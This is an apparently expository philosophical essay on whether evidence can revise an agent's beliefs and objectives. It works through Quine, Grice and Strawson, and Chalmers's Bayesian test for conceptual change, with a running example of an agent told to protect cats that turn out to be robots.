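# Can an agent's objectives be fixed in terms that evidence cannot revise?

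## The question, and how evidence changes belief

In philosophy and computer science, an agent is anything that chooses its actions based on beliefs and objectives. Evidence should change the beliefs. It is harder to settle whether evidence can also change the objectives, and whether a designer could word an objective so that evidence never changes it. Philosophers of language have argued since the mid-twentieth century over an older, related question, whether any sentence is safe from revision by evidence.

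An agent is instructed to protect cats. For years it feeds the creatures it calls cats and keeps them off the road. Then it learns that they are all machines, built to look and purr like animals. Does the instruction still apply to them? Did the evidence change what the agent is trying to do, or only what it believes about the things in its care? The case borrows from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that cats might turn out to be robots, which is the starting point of the dissertation *Could Cats Turn Out to Be Robots?* (1990).

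People who fully understand the story can still disagree about both answers. To see what they disagree about, we need a definite account of how evidence changes belief, and then of what an objective is.

### Credences, updating and utility

The standard account of belief change is Bayesian. It replaces all-or-nothing belief with a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, written P(S) for a sentence S. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, credences should first of all obey the rules of probability. None should be negative, and credences in a set of rival possibilities that covers every case should sum to 1. One well-known argument for this uses bets. Someone with credence 0.75 in a sentence and 0.30 in its negation will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the sentence is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. Exactly one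 of the bets pays, so this person spends $105 and gets back $100 either way.

The second requirement concerns change over time. Let E be the agent's total evidence, meaning everything it has learned in the period in question. Conditionalization is the rule that the new credence in S should equal the old credence in S given E:

P_new(S) = P_old(S | E) = P_old(S and E) / P_old(E), where P_old(E) is above 0.

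The agent sets its credence in every possibility that conflicts with E to zero and scales up the rest by a common factor so that they sum to 1. Suppose the cat-protecting agent carries one of the things it protects through a metal detector, and the alarm sounds. The middle column shows its credences before the alarm.

| Possibility | Before | After the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Animal, alarm silent | 0.94 | 0 |
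| Animal, alarm sounds | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Machine, alarm silent | 0.01 | 0 |
| Machine, alarm sounds | 0.03 | 0.60 |

The agent's credence that it was carrying an animal has fallen from 0.96 to 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.40. E must be the agent's total evidence, so if the agent also noticed that the creature was wearing a steel collar, E has to include the collar, and the resulting credence may be quite different.

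The odds between the two possibilities that survived the alarm were 2 to 3 both before and after it. The agent's credence in "animal" conditional on the alarm therefore stayed at 0.40, and the only change was that the agent became certain of the alarm. Rigidity is the condition that learning E leaves every credence conditional on E unchanged. An agent that becomes certain of E and satisfies rigidity conditionalizes, since P_new(S) = P_new(S | E) = P_old(S | E).

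An agent that gives a sentence S probability 1 can never lower that probability by conditionalizing, because if P_old(S) is exactly 1, then P_old(S | E) is also 1 for any E to which the agent gave nonzero credence. This guarantees that the agent will keep believing S, but not that it was entitled to be so sure in the first place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Bayesians disagree about whether a coherent agent may have credence 0 or 1 in a sentence whose truth depends on how the world happens to be. This report is therefore concerned with a stronger kind of immunity. A sentence is immune to revision in this sense if no evidence could make it rational to reject the sentence while its meaning stays the same.

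Objectives enter through a second set of numbers. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for the outcomes the agent prefers, and the agent tries to choose the action with the highest expected utility. That is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes of an action, weighted by the agent's credence that the action will lead to each:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over the outcomes o.

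Suppose an agent assigns a value of 10 to rescuing an animal from a flooded cellar and 0 to rescuing a machine. The effort of a rescue subtracts 3 in either case, and staying put is worth 0. If the agent's credence that the creature in the cellar is an animal is 0.96, the rescue has an expected utility of 9.6 − 3 = 6.6. At a credence of 0.40, the expected utility is 4 − 3 = 1, so the agent still attempts the rescue. If a further test lowers the credence to 0.20, the expected utility falls to 2 − 3 = −1, and the agent stays where it is. The evidence has reversed the agent's behaviour without changing its utility function.

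In this model, evidence changes P but not U, which seems to be the separation a designer would want. However, the example depends on an answer to the question it was meant to illustrate. The instruction was to protect cats, and someone had already turned that into values of 10 for an animal and 0 for a machine. The formulas assume that the meanings of the sentences and outcomes are settled and will stay settled. This assumption came under attack in 1951.

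### Quine's two claims

Philosophers have traditionally held that observation cannot overturn two kinds of sentence. An analytic sentence is true in virtue of its meaning. An a priori sentence is one that a person can know without relying on experience for justification. "No bachelor is married" is the stock example of both, since we can tell that it is true from its meaning, without surveying bachelors.

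In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) argued that no sharp boundary separates analytic sentences from the rest. He spends most of the article criticizing attempts to define the boundary. "No unmarried man is married" is a truth of logic, and replacing "unmarried man" with its synonym "bachelor" turns it into "No bachelor is married." But Quine could find no account of synonymy that did not already rely on analyticity, or on some other notion that needed explaining just as much. Chalmers, who defends the a priori, sets this complaint aside in *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"* (2011), where he remarks that similar circles arise for causation, freedom and value.

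The paragraph of "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" with the most lasting influence comes near the end. It claims that "any statement can be held true come what may", provided one adjusts enough of one's other beliefs, and that "no statement is immune to revision". Chalmers points out that both claims would be dull if they were only about psychology, since people can and do cling to anything, but they have consequences if they are about what a rational person may do. The first makes every sentence analytic if an analytic sentence is one that can rationally be held true whatever happens, and the second makes no sentence analytic if an analytic sentence is one that can never rationally be rejected, so neither definition separates analytic sentences from the rest.

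Quine's argument for the claims starts from a fact about testing theories that the physicist Pierre Duhem had already noticed. A hypothesis H rarely predicts anything by itself. It needs auxiliary assumptions A, such as assumptions about the instruments or the number of planets. If H and A together imply an observation O, and O fails to occur, it follows only that H and A are not both true. In *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism*, Verhaegh illustrates this with two planets. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's law predicted, astronomers kept the law and gave up an assumption about how many planets there were, which led them to Neptune. Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, but astronomers eventually solved that problem by giving up Newton's law. The two problems had the same logical structure, so logic alone did not determine whether to give up the law or an auxiliary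 assumption.

Quine extended this from physics to everything a person believes. He described beliefs as a "man-made fabric" that touches experience only at its edges. A report that there are brick houses on Elm Street lies near the edge, where a walk down the street would normally settle it, while the laws of logic lie far inside. But a determined believer can keep believing the report by pleading hallucination, and some physicists had proposed giving up the law of the excluded middle (that every statement is either true or not) to simplify quantum mechanics. People choose among the possible revisions by favoring simplicity and disturbing their other beliefs as little as possible. So on Quine's view, people are more reluctant to revise some sentences than others, but the difference is one of degree.

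This reasoning has a gap that matters for the Bayesian picture. Logic does not force one to give up H, but that does not make it reasonable to keep H. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whom Verhaegh discusses, gives the example of a woman who takes a pregnancy test. She may suspect a false result, but it would be unreasonable for her to change her estimate of how reliable such tests are merely because of this result. Verhaegh defends Quine by replying that Quine's thesis was only ever about logic and left the reasonable choices to pragmatic maxims. This saves the thesis, but the claim that logic permits every repair is much weaker than the claim that rationality does, and only the stronger claim threatens the idea that some sentences are rationally immune to revision.

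Defenders of the a priori can simply reply that a priori knowledge never needed to be immune to revision. Someone may know a mathematical claim by reasoning alone and still have grounds to doubt it on hearing that a leading mathematician thinks it false. Chalmers accepts this point but is unwilling to rely on it alone, because on a common traditional view at least some a priori justification cannot be defeated, and Quine has not shown that view to be wrong.

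### Rejecting a sentence and changing what it means

Grice and Strawson (1956) gave the more searching reply in *In Defense of a Dogma*. They conceded that people might come to reject any form of words, but distinguished two ways this could happen. A person might admit that what the words expressed was false, or might change or drop a concept, so that the same words now express something else. If "bachelor" came to mean a sociable man, people would stop assenting to "No bachelor is married" without having discovered anything about bachelors. On this account, an analytic sentence is one that nobody could rationally reject while it keeps its meaning, and Quine's second claim does not rule out such sentences.

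Grice and Strawson also tried to show that people have a working grasp of the difference. In their example, one man claims that his neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's Theory of Types, a piece of advanced logic. His listener does not believe him, but would have to if the child explained the theory and answered questions on it. A second man claims that the three-year-old is an adult, and insists that he means it literally. His listener does not know what to disbelieve. Whatever creature the man produced, people would say at most that they now saw what he had meant.

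It is unclear which of these conversations the remark "cats are machines" belongs to. It sounds more astonishing than unintelligible, which puts it in the conversation about the Theory of Types. Yet many people would say that being an animal is part of what "cat" means. Grice and Strawson granted that there may be cases, perhaps especially in science, where it would be pointless to press the question of whether a concept had changed. They denied only that unclear cases show that there are no clear ones, which seems right as far as it goes.

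Quine's defenders can reply that people need help only with the unclear cases. On their behalf, Chalmers formulates a demand for a principled line between revisions that involve conceptual change (a change in what a term means for the agent) and revisions that do not. He finds a hint of this demand in Quine's own paragraph, which ends by asking how revising a law of logic differs in principle from the shift by which Kepler superseded Ptolemy, or Darwin Aristotle. Quine was more explicit in a 1962 letter, which Verhaegh quotes. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum had objected that one can save "Ordinary buttermilk is highly toxic to humans" by using "buttermilk" to mean arsenic, but that this makes the thesis trivial. Quine cheerfully agreed that it was probably trivial, and added that "the cleavage between meaning and fact" was part of what he was questioning.

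From the 1970s, Quine conceded that a sentence could be called analytic if every speaker learns that it is true in learning its words. He also wrote that a logician who tries to deny the law of non-contradiction only changes the subject. But Verhaegh shows that Quine did not treat such sentences as specially protected from revision. Interpreters avoid attributing obvious falsehoods, logical or not, to the people they translate, and in Quine's words "obviousness resists change but does not preclude it".

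Bong (2015), in *A Quinean Critique of Chalmers' Epistemic Two-Dimensional Semantics*, argues that no principled line separates revisions that involve conceptual change from those that don't. If sentences have support only as parts of a whole theory, and the evidence never singles out one best theory, then every sentence is justified in the same way. The first premise does little to support this conclusion. Grice and Strawson had already observed that two sentences can count as synonymous if the same experiences would confirm both to the same degree, given the same assumptions about everything else. That test is consistent with the first premise and still distinguishes sentences that match in meaning from those that don't. The premise about evidence is harder to answer, because it suggests that two reasonable people could revise their beliefs differently after the same surprise, with nothing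 to show which of them had changed a concept.

### What there is to protect

The dispute conflates three things that one might want to protect from evidence. Take the sentence "All cats are animals". One might want to protect its truth, so that the agent never has reason to reject it. One might want to protect its meaning, so that the agent does not keep the words but start using "animal" for anything that moves and purrs. Or one might want to ensure that the sentence still has something to apply to. Quine noted that a general term may be true of many things, one, or none, and that its meaning is distinct from the things it is true of. For example, "centaur" has a meaning even though there are no centaurs for it to apply to.

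An agent can have some of these protections without the others. Suppose it stipulates that nothing counts as a cat unless it is an animal. As long as the stipulation stands, "All cats are animals" is true and its meaning is fixed. The sentence remains true after the discovery about the machines, in the way that "All centaurs are animals" is true, because no cat exists to be an exception. No definition could have guaranteed that there were cats, since a definition settles only what would count as one.

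An objective raises the same three questions, except that "protect cats" is neither true nor false, so the question about truth becomes a question about the value the agent puts on an outcome. The Bayesian account protects this value from revision by evidence, because conditionalization changes the probabilities P and the account has no rule by which evidence changes the utilities U. It does not guarantee that the terms used to describe outcomes in U will keep their meaning, or that anything fits them.

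So the agent in the opening example might end up in any of three positions. It might conclude that cats are machines and go on guarding them, with its objective unchanged. It might conclude that there never were any cats. Then, if its utility function counts safe cats and it expects none in future, every available action scores zero, and its objective, though unchanged, no longer favours one action over another. Or the discovery might have broadened its concept of a cat from a kind of animal to anything that looks and purrs like one, so that it goes on guarding the machines under the old instruction but with a different objective. An observer who saw only what the agent did next could not tell the first case from the third.

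## Testing whether a sentence was revised or changed its meaning

The observer at the end of the cat example did not know what the agent would have said about purring machines before it found any. In 1955 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, the main target of "Two Dogmas of Empiricism", proposed an account of meaning based on this kind of information. Chalmers later reworked it in Bayesian terms to meet the demand for a principled distinction between changing one's mind and changing one's concepts.

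### What a speaker would say about possible cases

Carnap wanted a procedure that a scientist could carry out. As Chalmers explains it in *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"*, an investigator who wants to know what a German speaker means by "Pferd" describes logically possible cases and asks whether the speaker would apply the word to the things in them. The answers reveal the word's intension, which Chalmers, following a suggestion Carnap made elsewhere, defines as a function from possible cases to whatever the word applies to in each. A sentence's intension is a function from possible cases to true or false. Nobody could ask a speaker about every case, but on Carnap's view the speaker's dispositions to answer fix the intension, even for cases that never come up.

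Quine had complained that the notion of an intension was "foggy, mysterious, and not really understandable". Carnap replied by defining the suspect notions using the procedure. Two expressions are synonymous for a speaker if they have the same intension. A sentence is analytic for a speaker if its intension gives "true" in every possible case. An expression has changed its meaning between two dates if the speaker would have answered differently about at least one case on the two dates.

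Suppose the designers of the cat-protecting agent had asked it, both before and after the discovery, "If the furry creatures in people's houses turned out to be machines, would they be cats?" The three positions the agent might end up in would produce different pairs of answers.

| Where the agent ends up | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Cats are machines, objective unchanged | Yes | Yes |
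| There never were any cats | No | No |
| Concept of a cat has broadened | No | Yes |

An agent whose concept has broadened guards the machines, and an agent whose concept is unchanged may guard them too, but the two gave different answers beforehand. Chalmers calls a judgment prefigured if the speaker's earlier dispositions already contained it, and postfigured if they did not. On Carnap's account, a postfigured judgment is a sign of conceptual change.

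Chalmers thinks this account is broadly right but too simple. A woman who miscalculates might judge that 36 + 27 = 73 and be disposed to judge it true in every possible case. On this account, the sentence would be analytic for her, although it is false. Chalmers therefore replaces what the speaker would say with what she would say if she reasoned ideally. This gives up Carnap's hope of an operational definition, because an investigator cannot simply observe ideal reasoning.

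The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that "water" picks out H2O in every possible world, even for speakers who know no chemistry. This raises another difficulty, because such speakers cannot work out from a description of a world what "water" applies to there. Chalmers avoids the problem by asking them to suppose that the world described is the actual one. If the liquid in our lakes turned out to be another substance, XYZ, people would plausibly say that water was XYZ. Likewise, the question for the cat-protecting agent is what to say if the creatures around it turn out to be machines, not whether cats could have been machines in some other history.

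The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck asks what language the investigator should use to describe the cases. Chalmers concedes that this is a gap. If the words in the descriptions change meaning, a speaker's answers about "cat" may change even though the meaning of "cat" has not. Chalmers also worries that the ideal reasoning in his account may have to be a priori, in which case the account relies on one of the notions it was meant to defend. Both worries led him to an alternative that needs neither complete descriptions of possible cases nor the notion of the a priori.

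### The principle CS

The alternative applies conditionalization to sentences. Chalmers labels the principle CS: if an agent is fully rational, acquires total evidence E between two times, and the content of a sentence S does not change between those times, then

P_new(S) = P_old(S | E).

Bayesians more often state conditionalization for propositions, the things that sentences express. CS follows if an agent's credence in a sentence is its credence in the proposition the sentence expresses at the time. When a sentence comes to express a different proposition, the agent's credence in the sentence can jump even if the agent conditionalizes perfectly on every proposition.

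The test is to apply CS in reverse. If the two credences differ and E was the agent's total evidence, then either the agent was not fully rational or the content of S changed. The test excludes sentences with words like "now", whose content changes all the time without any conceptual change. A match between the credences does not prove that the content of S stayed the same. In *Quinean Holism, Analyticity, and Diachronic Rational Norms*, Topey gives the example of someone for whom "equilateral" comes to mean "equiangular". Her credence in the sentence "All equilateral triangles in Euclidean geometry are equiangular" stays at 1 throughout, as CS would lead one to expect, even though the sentence's meaning has changed.

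Chalmers's main example is a man called Fred, who asserts "All bachelors are untidy". When Fred comes across evidence of a tidy, unmarried man of 25, he says the man is not a bachelor because bachelors must be over 30. Later he hears of a 35-year-old bachelor with a spotless apartment, and says the man is untidy because his sock drawer is a mess. Fred can hold on to the sentence forever if he keeps responding in these ways.

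To find out whether the remark about age changed the meaning of "bachelor", we need to know Fred's credence in B given E before he had the evidence. In one version of the story, Fred had always used "bachelor" for unmarried men over 30 (an invented cutoff), and in the other he used it for unmarried men of any age.

| | Over 30 all along | Any age |
|---|---|---|
| P_old(B) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| P_old(E) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
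| P_old(B and E) | 0.045 | 0.002 |
| P_old(B given E) | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| P_new(B), as Fred reports it | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The figure of 0.04 allows for the chance that appearances were misleading, perhaps because the man's mother had just cleaned. The two Freds assert the same sentence with the same confidence before and after the evidence comes in. The Fred who meant men over 30 by "bachelor" all along has an odd concept, but he has conditionalized correctly, and his judgment was prefigured. The other Fred should have lowered his confidence to 0.04 but did not. His judgment was postfigured, so he has either changed what he means by "bachelor" or made a reasoning mistake.

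We cannot tell from the numbers which of these happened, but Fred's confidence in other sentences could give further signs. If the word has changed its meaning, he should also have become much less confident of "Some bachelors are 25", although he has learned nothing that counts against there being unmarried men of that age. If his credence in that sentence has not moved, it looks more like he is protecting a favourite opinion. But this means interpreting a pattern, and Chalmers lists among the objections to his analysis that no principled line separates conceptual change from irrationality. He does not need that line for his dispute with Quine, because the fact that irrational people can hold on to any belief has no bearing on whether any sentences are analytic. So if every postfigured case involves either conceptual change or irrationality, none of them shows that a rational person can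 hold on to B while B keeps its meaning.

### The robots from Mars

Let C be "All cats are animals", and let E be evidence that the furry, apparently feline creatures in our houses are remote-controlled robots from Mars, while the other creatures we see are organic. Putnam held that if we discovered this, we would reject C. Chalmers uses this version of the example in *Constructing the World, Chapter 7*, a handout on the book version of his argument.

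Suppose that before the discovery an agent's credence in C is 0.9999 and its credence in E is one in 100,000. These figures do not determine its credence in C given E, because E is so improbable that the agent could be almost certain of C and still be prepared to abandon it if the robots turned up. If the agent's credence in C and E together is one in a million, its credence in C given E is 0.10, so it should lower its credence in C to 0.10 when it makes the discovery. Its earlier credences prefigure this judgment, and nothing suggests that "cat" has changed its meaning. Chalmers says that in that case C was never a priori, at least if a priori truths are those that ideal reflection could make a person certain of.

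Suppose instead that the agent's credence in C given E was 0.99, so it expected that if the purring things were robots, they would not be cats. If it then discovers that they are robots, says that cats are not animals, and reports a credence of 0.10 in C, its judgment is postfigured, and it has either reasoned badly or changed its concept. The same is true of any agent that starts with a credence of exactly 1 in C and later reports a lower one, because conditionalization cannot lower a credence of 1.

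Two people who answer Putnam's question about cats differently may have had different credences in C given E all along. In that case they associate different intensions with "cat", and neither need be mistaken. The test may be hard to apply, though, because few people had any opinion about feline robots before they read Putnam. When a reader thinks the story through and decides that the robots would be cats, she may be finding out what she meant all along or making up her mind for the first time. The test assumes that there was already an answer to find, at least for an ideal reasoner.

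Topey reports that Schroeter, Neta and Rupert have attacked this assumption, arguing in different ways that a rational person cannot in general be expected to know the right response to an experience before having it. Chalmers answers that someone who merely supposes that she has certain evidence can in principle reason in the same way, and with the same justification, as someone who has it. Rupert replies that human beings lack the imagination to do this, so the requirement holds only for a highly idealized kind of rationality. Topey partly sides with Chalmers, holding that the idealized notion is coherent, which is all the argument against Quine needs. Applying the test to a real agent requires more than coherence, because the agent may have no settled credence in C given E to report.

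### What Quine would need

The test restates Quine's two claims in terms of conditional credences. One is that any statement can be held true come what may. For rational people who do not change their concepts, this requires that P(S | E) be high, or at least not low, for every sentence S and every possible body of evidence E. Chalmers calls this obviously false. The stronger version fails because an agent's credences in S and in its negation, given E, sum to 1, so they cannot both be high. The weaker version would mean that no evidence ever makes anything improbable. The Fred who used "bachelor" for unmarried men of any age is a counterexample, since his credence in B given E was 0.04.

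The claim that no statement is immune to revision requires much less. For each sentence S, there need only be some possible evidence E on which the rational credence in S is low. Chalmers objects that Quine gave no good reason to believe this, though he does not call it obviously false. A person can always restore consistency by adjusting other beliefs, but this does not show that their earlier credence in S given E was low, and many of the adjustments may be postfigured, as Fred's was. An apparent expert's denial would be suitable evidence against almost any sentence, but Chalmers thinks it unclear whether an ideally rational person would give up an a priori claim because of it. He also thinks the revisability claim fails for conditionals whose antecedents describe a whole scenario with all its evidence, which need a separate argument.

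Topey gives a better reason for Quine's claim. Quine thought that people should choose among systems of belief for their simplicity, continuity with earlier beliefs, predictive scope and capacity to extend to new phenomena. These are virtues of whole systems, so for any given sentence there might be evidence on which all the best systems leave it out, and nothing about the sentence itself rules this out in advance. Topey admits that the argument is not conclusive, because some sentence might belong to a best system whatever the evidence was. But it does answer Chalmers's complaint that the claim has no grounds, and it poses some challenge to anyone who thinks that a particular sentence is an exception.

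Logic is the obvious candidate for an exception. In a Bayesian framework, the ordinary rules of probability assign 1 to every logical truth, so an agent who conditionalizes can never give up the law of the excluded middle, which Quine had counted as revisable. According to Topey, most of Quine's followers believe that some bodies of evidence could make it rational to change one's logic. Anyone who accepts the ordinary rules for sentences has already rejected that view.

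### Whether the test begs the question

CS requires that the content of S does not change. Quine doubted that we understand what it is for content to change, so Chalmers may seem to assume what he set out to prove. *Constructing the World, Chapter 7* gives a two-part answer. On a modest view of the project, the charge does not matter. Someone who already accepts a priori truths can use the framework to show that they are compatible with everything Quine observed about keeping and giving up sentences. Most philosophers do not think that such notions need an independent foundation, for the same reasons that they reject Quine's complaint about circular definitions.

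On the more ambitious view, Chalmers claims to have broken some way into Quine's circle. The test assumes only that we have some grasp of conditional credence and rationality. These notions are normative, since they concern what an agent should believe, but they are not obviously notions of meaning. Chalmers holds that they are nonetheless connected to meaning. If someone accepts A and "if A then B", and later refuses to accept B, then either she is being irrational or one of the sentences has changed its meaning. We can therefore use judgments about rationality to detect changes of meaning. He cautions against overstating this, because it is unclear whether one can understand ideal conditional credence completely independently of the a priori.

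A Quinean could avoid the argument by rejecting norms of rationality altogether, and Chalmers reads Quine as sceptical about them. Topey thinks this is a misreading. Quine wrote that in his approach normative epistemology becomes a branch of engineering, "the technology of anticipating sensory stimulation", and he called it a scientific error to believe in Homer's gods. If Topey is right, Quine is not entitled to avoid Chalmers's argument this way. According to Topey, he must then explain why rational people are not at fault when they seem to violate conditionalization for sentences, as Fred might if he decided for good reasons to use "bachelor" more narrowly. A change of meaning seems to be the only explanation available.

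In this version, the claim that sentences have meanings is inferred from the need to explain something Quine himself should accept, rather than assumed. I think this fairly answers the charge of begging the question, provided the exceptions to conditionalization are real.

### Ebbs and "Quinean Updates"

The philosopher Gary Ebbs, replying to Chalmers in 2014, accepted that an agent who conditionalizes has to keep something constant, but denied that the same thing has to stay constant when we ask whether a belief is open to revision. On his account, conditionalization requires a sentence to keep its conceptual role, which is roughly its place in the agent's reasoning. A rational agent can commit herself to conditionalizing for as long as that role stays constant, and still consistently accept that all her beliefs are open to rational revision.

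In the robot case, one kind of constancy might hold without the other. Suppose an agent's credence in "All cats are animals", given evidence of the robots, was 0.99. She then meets the robots, decides that her earlier policy was poor, and rejects the sentence. Her rules for connecting evidence with the word "cat" have changed, so CS no longer applies. Yet she might reasonably insist that she is still talking about the creatures she always called cats and has discovered something surprising about them. This would be conceptual change or irrationality under Chalmers's test, but under Ebbs's distinction it could be a discovery.

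The distinction shows that Chalmers needs the premise that a sentence cannot change its role in rational updating without changing its meaning. But if a belief can survive a change of role, Ebbs's side should explain when it does. Otherwise, Fred could claim with equal right to have discovered that bachelors are over 30. In the same reply, Ebbs held that it need not be irrational to change our "confirmational commitments" when we judge it useful, which comes close to letting agents reset their prior credences. Topey, who is otherwise sympathetic to Quine, objects that Quine's preference for continuity with earlier beliefs counts against resetting them arbitrarily.

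*Quinean Updates* (2018) defends the bolder thesis that Quine's two claims, properly understood, are largely consistent with Bayesianism, so Chalmers's criticisms do not apply to them. Topey distinguishes three readings of Quine. If Quine meant that it is always rationally permissible either to accept or to reject any sentence, he could not have called belief in Homer's gods an error. If he meant that for every sentence there is evidence that would require us to reject it, he contradicted his own claim that any statement can be held true come what may. Topey concludes, as Verhaegh does, that Quine was talking about logical consistency, and cites a later book in which Quine and Ullian say that holding on to a hypothesis "sometimes … requires madness". This reading does not conflict with CS, because a sentence can be logically consistent with the evidence and still have a conditional credence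 of 0.04.

One can also reconcile the claims with Bayesianism while still reading them as claims about credences. Conditionalization constrains how one agent's credences fit together over time, but it barely constrains the credences the agent starts with. The two Freds had equally coherent credences and would rightly respond to the same evidence in opposite ways. So for a great many sentences, one coherent agent would keep the sentence given certain evidence and another would give it up. Logical truths remain an exception under the ordinary rules of probability. But this reading concerns the variety of possible agents, while Chalmers's test concerns one agent at two times. The Fred whose credence should have fallen to 0.04 still violates conditionalization if he keeps his opinion, even if some other Fred could have kept his.

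### Whether word choice answers to evidence

Chalmers's argument requires that some people violate conditionalization for sentences and are still fully rational, because they have changed what they mean. Topey's own objection is that changing what one means can itself be rational or irrational. Someone who speaks a shared language should try to use its words as others do. Even in a private language, a man who kept accepting "All bachelors are untidy" by making it mean that Jupiter is larger than Mercury would have made some sort of mistake. So there are facts about what a sentence ought to mean for an agent, given the agent's evidence.

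This complicates the notion of a conditional credence. When an agent supposes that E is true and considers S, which meaning should S have? There are two possible rules:

When S is read with its current meaning, P_old(S | E) = P_old(p | E), where p is the proposition that S ought to express on the evidence the agent has now.

If S is read with its updated meaning, then P_old(S | E) = P_old(q | E), where q is the proposition that S ought to express given the agent's present evidence and E.

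Topey argues for the updated meaning with an example. He accepts "All vixens are foxes". If several thousand English speakers told him that not all vixens are foxes, he would have very good evidence that he was using the words differently from everyone else, and he ought to change his usage and reject the sentence, with a credence of, say, 0.05. If he merely supposes that this has happened and uses the current meaning, his conditional credence stays close to 1, because he is still thinking about female foxes. He would then have to accept the sentence when he supposes the evidence but reject it when he gets the evidence, which he finds strange. With the updated meaning, both credences are 0.05.

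The updated-meaning rule removes the exception in Fred's case. Let p be the proposition that all unmarried men are untidy, and q the proposition that all unmarried men over 30 are. Suppose that Fred's credence given E was 0.04 in p and 0.90 in q. If meeting the tidy 25-year-old gave him good reason to switch B's meaning from p to q, then a fully rational Fred would have foreseen this, and his earlier credence in B given E would already have been 0.90. If it gave him no such reason, he was irrational to switch. Either way, no fully rational person violates conditionalization, so there is nothing left for a notion of meaning to explain. Topey talks of meanings here only for the sake of argument. A Quinean can keep the credences in sentences and drop the propositions.

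The natural objection is that reasons for choosing words are practical, whereas conditionalization is about what the evidence supports. Fred's new use of "bachelor" might be inconvenient without making any of his beliefs unreasonable. Chalmers agrees that some choices about what words should mean are better than others, but regards the reasons as practical. Topey answers that the objection assumes a sharp boundary between practical and evidential reasons, which Quine rejected along with the boundary between analytic and synthetic sentences. This is a good reply for persuading a Quinean, but it gives someone who accepts the boundary no reason to reject it. Topey admits that the case for the updated-meaning rule is not conclusive. But Topey argues that a Quinean who grants for the sake of argument that sentences have meanings is committed to the rule, because the current-meaning rule would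 require agents to separate the choice of language cleanly from questions of fact.

The vixens example suggests that people can apply both rules. If we asked Topey whether he would still assent to the sentence after hearing from all those speakers, he would say no. If we asked whether, in that case, all the animals he now calls vixens would be foxes, he would say yes. Chalmers's test works if the agent answers the question about its present use of the word. But asking that question assumes that present use can be separated from later use, which Quine doubted. The test is therefore useful to people who already believe in sameness of meaning, but it gives others only a weak reason to accept it.

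The choice between the questions also matters for the cat-protecting agent. Suppose that meeting the machines would reasonably lead it to broaden its concept of a cat. If its designers ask in advance whether it would then call the machines cats, it should say yes, and it will say yes again afterwards. The agent whose concept never changed will give the same answers. The designers can tell the two apart only by asking whether the machines would be cats in the sense in which the agent uses the word now.

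## Conditionals that include all the evidence in their antecedent

When designers ask the cat-protecting agent about machines before it has met any, it answers with the conditional "if the creatures are machines, they are cats." The agent might retract this answer if it learned that somebody had replaced the original animals with the machines last week. The designers could add this detail to the question, but another discovery could overturn the new answer too. Chalmers takes this process to its limit by including in the antecedent all the evidence the agent will ever receive, so that no further evidence can overturn the answer.

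A complete scenario D fully describes a way the world might be, including all the evidence the agent receives in it. For a sentence S, the scenario conditional "if D, then S" is false only when D is true and S is false. In *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"*, Chalmers argues that if an agent's credence in S given D is high, no evidence should make its credence in the scenario conditional low. If so, some sentences are immune to revision within a Bayesian framework.

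### The two cases

Suppose the agent conditionalizes on its total evidence E. Either D includes E as the agent's total evidence up to that time, or it does not.

If D contains a different record of what the agent has learned, E rules D out, so P(D | E) = 0. A conditional of this kind is true whenever its antecedent is false, so the agent's credence in "if D, then S" is 1.

If D does include E, the conditional can be false only if D is true and S is false:

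P(if D, then S | E) = 1 − P(D and not S | E) = 1 − P(D | E) × (1 − P(S | D and E)).

Since E is already part of D, adding it again changes nothing, and P(S | D and E) is just P(S | D). This gives

P(if D, then S | E) = 1 − P(D | E) × (1 − P(S | D)).

P(D | E) is at most 1, so the result is never below P(S | D).

Suppose that in scenario D the purring creatures are robots from Mars, that S is "Some cats are robots", and that the agent's credence in S given D is 0.95. If the evidence raises its credence in D to 0.2, its credence in the scenario conditional is 1 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.99. The figure of 0.2 is exaggerated to make the pattern easier to see, since no sensible agent would give a single complete scenario nearly that much credence.

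| Credence in D after the evidence | "If D, then S" | "If D, then not S" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9995 | 0.9905 |
| 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0, because the evidence conflicts with D | 1 | 1 |

While D is improbable, the agent is almost certain of both conditionals simply because it doubts their shared antecedent. Evidence for D then sharply lowers its confidence in "if D, then not S" but can never push its confidence in "if D, then S" below 0.95. The high credence in S given D protects the second conditional from this evidence. A high credence in a scenario conditional is not enough by itself.

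Testimony does not provide evidence against a conditional whose antecedent includes all the evidence. It was the most promising source of evidence against an arbitrary sentence, since an apparent expert can deny almost anything. But if an expert denies S in scenario D, the denial is part of D, and the agent's credence in S given D already takes it into account.

### What the argument assumes

The antecedent has to be complete, so including all the evidence the agent has so far is not enough. Donaldson (2014) gives an example in a review of Chalmers's 2012 book *Constructing the World*. Aurel has never been to Australia, but he knows from maps, pictures and other people's reports that there is an opera house in Sydney. Let E0 be all his evidence. On Chalmers's view, Aurel can know a priori that if E0, then there is an opera house in Sydney. Yet he cannot rule out on conceptual grounds that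 he is the victim of an elaborate practical joke. If he flew to Sydney and found no opera house, he would have to reject the conditional, because E0 would still be true and the consequent false. So the conditional is a priori but not immune to revision.

The same thing happens if D leaves out anything relevant that the agent could discover. Suppose D does not settle whether the robots replaced real animals last week, and learning that they did would lower the agent's credence in S given D from 0.95 to 0.30. If its credence in D were then 0.5, its credence in the conditional would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.65, well below the supposed minimum.

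Chalmers notes that his Bayesian arguments also work when the agent is unsure of its evidence and updates by a more general rule, due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Under Jeffrey's rule, the agent's new credence in a claim is a weighted average of its old credences in that claim given each of several rival accounts of the evidence. For a scenario conditional, none of these old credences is below P(S | D), so their average cannot be either.

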